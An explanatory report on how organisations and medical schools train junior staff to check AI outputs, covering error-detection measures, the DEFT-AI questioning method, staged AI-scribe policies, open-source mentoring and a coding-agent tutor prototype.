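In an invented example, a trainee checks 100 outputs, 20 of which contain deliberately planted errors. An expert has confirmed that the other 80 are correct, so the trainee won't lose marks for finding a real mistake. The trainee then takes a course and checks another 100 equally difficult outputs. The table shows two possible results, where d′, introduced earlier, measures how well the trainee tells right outputs from wrong ones.

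| | Before | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught, out of 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 22 | 8 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 27.5% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.96 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 73 | 87 |

Both courses raise the catch rate from 50% to 75%, but only course B teaches the trainee to recognise errors. Course A makes the trainee more willing to reject work but no better at telling correct work from incorrect work, and their mistakes rise from 18 to 27. The employer could have achieved the same thing by telling them to reject anything they felt unsure about. A report that gave only the catch rate would make the two courses look equally good.

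The difference is greater in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, a trainee who has taken course A catches two or three more errors than before, but also rejects about 173 more correct outputs.

Results from one trainee are also uncertain. A rise from 10 to 15 out of 20 could reflect anything from a slight fall in the true catch rate to a gain of almost 50 percentage points. To judge a course, an employer would have to combine the results of many trainees and compare them with those of people who took both tests without the course, since taking the first test is itself practice.

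Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found both patterns in an experiment. They tested ways of presenting an AI's answers, not training, but they scored people similarly. Eighty participants answered ten questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right about six of them.

| What people saw | Kept the AI's correct answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall score |
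|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its answer, but they also abandoned more of its correct answers and did no better overall. With only 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. People who saw the AI's explanations did better on both measures and scored significantly higher overall, but they still corrected less than half of its mistakes. Explanations did not help in the same way with visual puzzles, where people who saw them corrected only 16% of the AI's mistakes.

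### Evidence from real work

The methods differ in what they teach. No trial has yet shown that any of them helps supervisors catch more of an AI system's real errors at work, which is the result that matters most to employers.

| Method | What it mainly teaches | Who took part | When researchers measured the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | That AI makes mistakes | Students and online volunteers | During the task and minutes later |
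| Feedback on AI use | One's own habits with AI | Online volunteers | Minutes later |
| Cautious AI | How sure to be | Novices | Same session |
| AI coach | The work itself | Online volunteers | In the next two conversations |
| Threat image projection | The work itself | Working screeners | On the job, using planted threats |

Warnings and feedback on AI use are easy to provide and would suit almost any job, but they do not add domain knowledge, and practice with the cautious AI did not clearly add any. With the coach and the planted threats, people practise the job itself. There is some reason to expect more from that kind of training, because in the programming experiment, skill in Python was associated with finding hidden defects and familiarity with AI agents was not. But that experiment compared people who already had different skills, and nobody has directly compared a course about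 AI with a course in the work.

Threat image projection has the strongest case for working outside the laboratory, because airports use it every day on trained staff. But the evidence of transfer is only that screeners who detect more planted threats also tend to score higher on a certification test. This shows that the measure identifies good screeners, but not that practice with planted threats improved their skill.

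An organisation that already seeds errors could test, at little extra cost, whether feedback on them helps supervisors judge ordinary outputs. For six months, a randomly chosen half of its supervisors would get feedback on the seeded errors, while the other half would see the same errors without feedback. Experts would then recheck a random sample of the ordinary outputs that both groups had approved or rejected. But if errors were rare, the sample would have to be large, and rechecking it would probably cost more than the training.

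## How organisations train junior staff to supervise AI

Employers and medical schools can't wait for better trials, because their juniors already use AI. Some have adopted rules or teaching methods, while others have only proposed them. They disagree most about whether juniors should learn to do the work themselves before supervising AI or start supervising straight away.

### Managing AI from the first day

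Recruits at Goldman Sachs start managing AI agents as soon as they join, according to Kevin Sneader, who runs the bank's business in Asia-Pacific outside Japan. Hale (2026) reported his statement in October in *Top Goldman Sachs executive says new workers will be managing 'virtual army'*. A Chinese report, 金融界's *高盛高管：年轻银行家入职即管理AI智能体* (2026), adds that Sneader sees management passing from middle managers to frontline staff and does not know where the middle managers will go.

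Kevin Kamau, a product director at the invoice software company Basware, takes the opposite view in *You cannot supervise what you never learned to do* (Jones, 2026), an article contributed to The Next Web. Today's senior finance staff built their judgement by processing invoices and reconciling accounts by hand, and Kamau expects that new staff will never do that.

Both executives could be right, because Sneader described what recruits do but not how well they do it. A recruit can give agents tasks and pass on the results without being able to tell which are wrong. Neither executive offered evidence about errors, and Sneader's reported remarks do not cover how recruits learn to check the agents' work or how the bank tests them.

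Other Goldman executives share some of Kamau's concern. The News International's *Goldman Sachs CEO says AI is changing work, not eliminating jobs* (2026) reports that the bank expected to take on about 2,400 to 2,500 interns in 2026, but that its chief executive, David Solomon, was more worried about junior bankers not learning than about hiring numbers. Stenlund's *Goldman Sachs-chef varnar för dummare bankanställda* (2026) reports that Chris Churchman, a partner who leads one of the bank's AI working groups, warned that AI could weaken the next generation's ability to think independently. If middle managers do less managing, recruits may also lose the people who would have corrected their work.

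### DEFT-AI: questioning a trainee who has used AI

Senior doctors often teach by questioning a trainee who has just seen a patient. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, adapt this questioning for trainees who have consulted AI. Their method, DEFT-AI, has four steps: diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. A summary of the article, *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, describes what the senior doctor asks at each step.

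In this invented example, a trainee has seen a 70-year-old woman with swollen ankles. He asked an AI system about her, and it suggested heart failure and a drug to remove excess fluid.

A senior doctor first asks a trainee what he thought the diagnosis was before he asked the AI. He admits he hadn't decided. She then asks what he typed, and he replies, "Seventy-year-old woman, both ankles swollen for two weeks." From his answers, she knows that the AI's reasoning replaced his instead of adding to it.

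"What fits heart failure, and what doesn't?" she asks. The swelling fits, he says, but the patient isn't breathless, can lie flat and has clear lungs. "How did you check the AI's answer?" "I asked if it was sure, and it said yes." "What medicines does the patient take?" He looks at the notes. "She started amlodipine for blood pressure last month." He remembers that amlodipine often makes people's ankles swell, and says he never told the AI about it.

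For feedback, she asks what he would do differently. "Read the drug list, and write down my own ideas before I ask," he answers. She tells him he examined the patient well, since his findings were the evidence against heart failure. She adds that asking an AI system whether it is sure doesn't check anything.

Finally, she teaches him that doctors sometimes mistake a drug's side effect for a new disease and prescribe a second drug to treat it. She asks him to look up amlodipine in a drug reference, ask the AI his question again with the full drug list, and present his next patient without using AI.

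The teaching step also covers two ways of working with AI and when to use each. A "centaur" divides the work with the AI and keeps the critical decisions, while a "cyborg" works back and forth with it throughout. Abdulnour and colleagues recommend the centaur's approach for risky or uncertain tasks and the cyborg's for routine ones.

The method takes a few minutes of a senior doctor's time per case, and the doctor must know enough medicine to ask about the tablets. It also depends on the trainee admitting to using AI. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of teaching slides, warns that residents will use AI badly and in private if their seniors never discuss it. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes that supervisors periodically read trainees' AI logs, which would also show what a trainee left out of a prompt.

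DEFT-AI is used as teaching material. UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* introduces it to medical educators, and AAAAI (2026), the American allergists' academy, recommends it to those who train allergy specialists. But the original article is a review and did not test whether the training works. It cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model, but this is evidence only that students need training.

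The University of British Columbia Faculty of Medicine's *Generative AI in Clinical Reasoning & Documentation* (2026) turns the four steps into questions that students ask themselves, such as "What is MY differential before AI?" (A differential is a list of possible diagnoses.) This takes none of a senior doctor's time, but a student who forgot about the amlodipine would probably forget it again.

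### When to introduce AI

A June 2026 article in Nature Medicine argues that medical schools should introduce AI in three phases. According to a summary in Developments Today, students first show that they can reason without AI, then learn when to trust it and how to test its answers, and only then use it in clinical training under supervision. Nan Liu, one of the researchers, told Cottingham that the middle phase should include exercises in which students find and correct the AI's errors.

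Liu and colleagues think never-skilling happens in three ways. Because AI supplies the answers, students may not develop clinical reasoning. They may also not learn which outputs need checking, and they may stop noticing when they are unsure. The researchers accept that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in medical education, and rely on learning theory and early signs from other fields.

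The University of Cincinnati's medical school had its first AI application ready in autumn 2022, and its students now use AI exercises from their first year. When students handed in reflective essays written by ChatGPT, Laurah Turner adapted an AI coach to guide them through the reflection rather than banning AI. She is still reviewing the results.

Schools could combine the two approaches, because Cincinnati mostly uses AI to teach, whereas Liu wants to delay its use as a clinical tool. A school could give first-year students an AI coach and still make them pass a test without AI before they use it to diagnose anyone.

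*No Struggle, No Mastery*, an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, makes four proposals. Co-author Bimal Desai of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia explains them in an interview with Joseph in *Designing for Health*.

- In "commit, then compare", trainees give their own answer before they see the AI's. Before a hospital's software recommends an antibiotic for pneumonia, for example, it could ask which bacteria the trainee suspects and which drug they would choose.
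- AI could act as a "guardian angel", watching the doctor's work and pointing out gaps, such as a blood test that nobody repeated. Desai thinks this might be possible in about five years.
- Hospitals could set up AI-free zones, where trainees have to manage alone.
- In "precision education", software finds the gaps in each trainee's experience. Two trainees at Desai's hospital showed that patient records can reveal which kinds of case someone has not yet seen.

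Desai says there is no evidence yet that these are the best methods. He wants them because, although asthma is easy to recognise, recognising that a wheezing child does not have it takes experience with many children who do.

Making your own judgement before looking at the machine's is an old habit in medicine. Tony Girgis, a GP quoted in The Medical Republic's *The GP AI learning dilemma*, recalls that students learning to read heart tracings folded over the machine's printed interpretation until they had made their own. The same article describes an AI tool that offered three ways of dosing an antibiotic for a child with failing kidneys, each of which would have suited some patients. An experienced doctor would have called the infectious diseases team, an option the tool did not list. A trainee who reads the list first may simply choose from it, but thinking about the case beforehand gives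 them some chance of noticing the missing option.

### Rules already in force at medical schools

UBC lets medical students do very little clinical work with AI. UBC Faculty of Medicine's *Use of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Clinical Documentation* (2026) requires them to write all their own case notes and management plans in all four years. They must also reach each year's milestones without generative AI (UBC Faculty of Medicine, 2026). The University of Saskatchewan's *Procedures and Guidelines* gives the supervising doctor more discretion. Students there need the doctor's explicit permission before they use generative AI in a clinic.

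Queen's University in Ontario widens residents' permission to use AI scribes, the note-drafting software described earlier, in stages during a two-year residency. Queen's Family Medicine's *Use of AI Scribes by Resident Trainees Policy* (2026) sets out the stages.

| Months | What residents may do |
|---|---|
| 1–12 | Write every note themselves; look at AI examples and discuss them with a supervising doctor |
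| 13–18 | Use AI drafts, which they check and edit and a supervising doctor reviews |
| 19–24 | Use the scribe fully, with a supervising doctor's oversight |

Residents who need remedial training may not use scribes, and the programme can withdraw permission from anyone. The policy cites an estimate that 93% of AI-written chart summaries contain errors, mostly omissions. If that is roughly right, residents will get far more practice at finding errors than someone who supervises a system that is nearly always correct. They will learn from that practice only if the supervising doctor points out the errors they missed.

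The stages depend mainly on time served, and the policy doesn't mention a test of whether residents can find errors. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* instead proposes letting trainees use scribes only after supervisors have watched them write good notes without help. This would suit people who learn at different speeds, but would take more of the supervisors' time than a fixed schedule. The paper also calls for teaching that assesses whether trainees can find errors in AI-written notes.

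Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, propose exercises for testing both skills. After a simulated consultation, trainees would correct an AI draft containing planted errors, starting with a single obvious type. They would then work on drafts with correct facts but the wrong emphasis, and explain their edits. At regular intervals they would write a note without AI. Later they would decide whether to use, edit or reject drafts in situations that AI handles well or badly, such as a consultation with several speakers. They would also estimate how many errors they had caught and compare their estimate with the true number.

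In May 2026, Raka and colleagues looked at public material from the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding. Two had made AI part of the core curriculum and two were running pilots. None of the curricula they found covered AI scribes.

### Mentors in Google Summer of Code

Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software with guidance from experienced volunteer mentors. Some later become mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues read the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. Three of the six researchers work at Google, which runs the programme.

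Mentors used to judge newcomers by their work, but AI has made this unreliable. One mentor chose an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found they could not use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another mentor had a newcomer who said they could not submit more code until their AI allowance renewed. Asking questions did not always help either, as one mentor found when contributors replied with an AI-generated answer about why they had made a change.

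The participating organisations set their own rules on AI. Some ban it for certain work, but mentors found it almost impossible to prove that AI had written something. Others allow AI as long as newcomers understand what they submit. Mentors can check this by asking newcomers to justify their choices and describe how they tested the code, which also helps the newcomers learn. Some organisations watch applicants write code over a shared screen, which makes it harder for applicants to pass off an AI's answer as their own.

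All of this takes time. One mentor estimated that reviewing code took 20% to 30% longer when a contributor disclosed using AI, because the mentor ran extra tests. Another said contributors submitted 5,000 lines and expected a review within two days. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up.

Xing and colleagues therefore propose that organisations set their AI rules and number of newcomers together. An organisation could limit how many submissions each person has open, and stop granting new AI permissions when mentors are overloaded. Xing and colleagues did not interview newcomers, so the claim that newcomers learn less comes only from mentors.

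### Coding agents that teach

Software might take over some of the questioning. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes SHIELD, a prototype from the consulting firm Accenture that runs alongside a developer's coding agent. The agent records what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD searches this record for ideas the developer may not know and filters out those that seem trivial or familiar.

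In one example, an agent changes how a program resends failed payment messages. The program used to retry at fixed intervals, but now it waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay. SHIELD asks the developer to explain the idea behind the change. A language model judges the answer partly right, writes a short lesson, and asks another question to check whether the developer has understood. The questions wait in a queue, so they never interrupt the developer's work.

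A busy developer can also leave them there. A harder problem for juniors is that SHIELD can initially estimate what people know from code they wrote themselves, and someone who has always used agents may have written very little. The lessons also start from the agent's account of its reasoning, so a lesson could justify a faulty change and lead directly to mis-skilling. Mehra and colleagues have shown the prototype to coworkers at Accenture, who liked it, but have not yet tested whether anyone learns from it.

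Juniors also need to learn what to tell an agent. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026), a proposal for engineering courses, describes a study of beginners whose instructions to an AI had produced faulty code. The results depended on whether they had specified the inputs, outputs and unusual cases. Replacing their informal words with correct technical terms rarely helped. The trainee in the invented ankle case made the same kind of mistake by not telling the AI about the amlodipine.

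### Comparing the design choices

These programmes and proposals combine a few basic methods, but there is no strong evidence that any of these methods helps people supervise AI. Most of the evidence below comes from experiments described in earlier sections.

| Method | How it should help | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt first, consult AI second | Juniors have their own answer to compare with the AI's | Each task takes longer | Indirect: people who worked on puzzles longer before asking AI improved more, but they chose to do so |
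| Periods without AI | Juniors practise the whole task | Less output | Mixed: AI reduced learning in some experiments and increased it in others |
| Explaining reasoning aloud | Reveals gaps that a correct answer can hide | Senior staff's time | Weak: mentors' accounts |
| Shadowing senior reviewers | Juniors see what an expert checks and why | Senior staff's time, and enough seniors to watch | Indirect: young engineers who worked near experienced colleagues later wrote better code |
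| Simulated cases | Juniors meet rare errors and learn the right answer | Writing cases and keeping them up to date | Moderate for finding rare targets, mostly in laboratories, and the effect fades quickly |
| Authority that grows with tested skill | Limits the harm juniors can do while they learn | Tests and double-checking | Untested: Raka and colleagues call the right timing an open question |

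Attempting the task first works well for diagnosis, where a trainee can make a guess in a minute, but less well for programming, where a developer who has already written the code has little use for the agent. A junior developer could instead write something smaller before reading the agent's work, such as a list of tests the code must pass. In the programming experiment with hidden defects, most failures came from people who never ran a relevant check, so listing tests first might help with the most common problem, though nobody has tried it.

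Periods without AI need careful planning. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* proposes "Reasoning Cleanrooms", scheduled exercises and assessments where trainees work from the raw data to a hypothesis on their own. Trainees then practise the thinking as well as the routine steps, which matters because the airline pilots who still flew well by hand had trouble navigating without their computers. But trainees working alone don't practise finding someone else's mistakes, so they would also need exercises in checking.

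Asking junior staff to explain AI-written code aloud is a better way to find gaps in their understanding than to prove their skill. A junior who cannot say why the code waits longer after each failure is not ready to approve it, but being able to explain this does not guarantee that they will catch the next bug. The explanation has to be live, because a written one may come from the AI.

Shadowing is the least developed of these methods in the published programmes. Queen's comes closest by letting first-year residents discuss AI-written notes with a supervising doctor. An employer could start by asking a junior to predict each objection while watching a partner mark up an AI draft. But this takes a senior's time, and a firm may be reluctant to pay for it if the junior could soon leave for a competitor.

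Simulations can be simple. *Chart Smarter Not Harder* describes a pilot course that gives first-year physician assistant students a ten-minute introduction to AI scribes. The students then act out a scripted consultation in pairs, edit the AI's note and get comments from a teacher. After that, they use the scribe with an actor playing a patient. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes exam stations where trainee surgeons accept or override an AI's advice and justify their choice. Some of the advice would have to be right, so that examiners could count how often trainees wrongly override it.

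### Deciding when a junior is ready

The programmes and proposals also differ in what a junior has to show before getting more freedom.

| Programme or proposal | Status | What a junior has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Queen's Family Medicine | In force | Mainly months of training completed |
| Some Summer of Code organisations | In use | Ability to write code live or explain it |
| Three phases in Nature Medicine | Proposal | Ability to reason without AI, then to judge its answers |
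| Raka and colleagues | Proposal | Share of planted errors caught, and good notes written without AI |
| SHIELD | Prototype | Answers that satisfy a language model |

Even a good test cannot replace checking the junior's real work, and that checking becomes less informative as their authority grows. In a hypothetical example, a junior reviews 40 outputs a day, two of which are wrong, and catches 60% of the errors. Over a five-day week, they miss four of the ten errors. A senior colleague rechecks some of the outputs, spends five minutes on each, and finds every error in them.

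| Stage | Share rechecked | Senior's time per day | Missed errors the senior finds per week | Errors that get through per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 3 hours 20 minutes | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 50 minutes | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 20 minutes | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The first stage is so expensive that an employer will want to end it quickly. By the third stage, the senior finds an error the junior missed only once every two and a half weeks. If the junior grew careless and their catch rate fell to 40%, the senior would find one about every eight working days, and it could take months to tell that decline from bad luck. An employer who gives juniors more authority would therefore need another way to notice a decline, such as occasionally planting errors for the junior to catch.

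### What programmes measure

Reports on trainees who use AI scribes mostly cover how many people took part, how much time they saved and how they felt about it. Raka and colleagues describe a study at five American academic health centres in which clinicians who adopted scribes spent an average of 13 minutes less on records per eight scheduled hours, while residents spent 94 minutes less. In a pilot with 47 trainees at Yale, 91.5% adopted the scribe and their average mental workload score fell from 56 to 43. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* reports that small pilots with residents suggest greater satisfaction and less burnout in the short term. It found no courses on reviewing the scribes' output, only vendors' instructions for using their software.

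Another pilot, with 48 residents and nearly 1,000 notes, led to seven recommendations. According to AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), these include mastering documentation before using AI and requiring a person to edit every draft. An employer can easily confirm that someone edited a draft, but a resident can meet the requirement by correcting a comma while overlooking a missing symptom.

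Raka and colleagues found no study that measured whether trainees catch the errors in the notes they sign, so the time savings are hard to interpret. A resident who saves 94 minutes may have checked every draft carefully or signed them all unread. A programme that measures only time would give a higher rating to the resident who skipped the checking.
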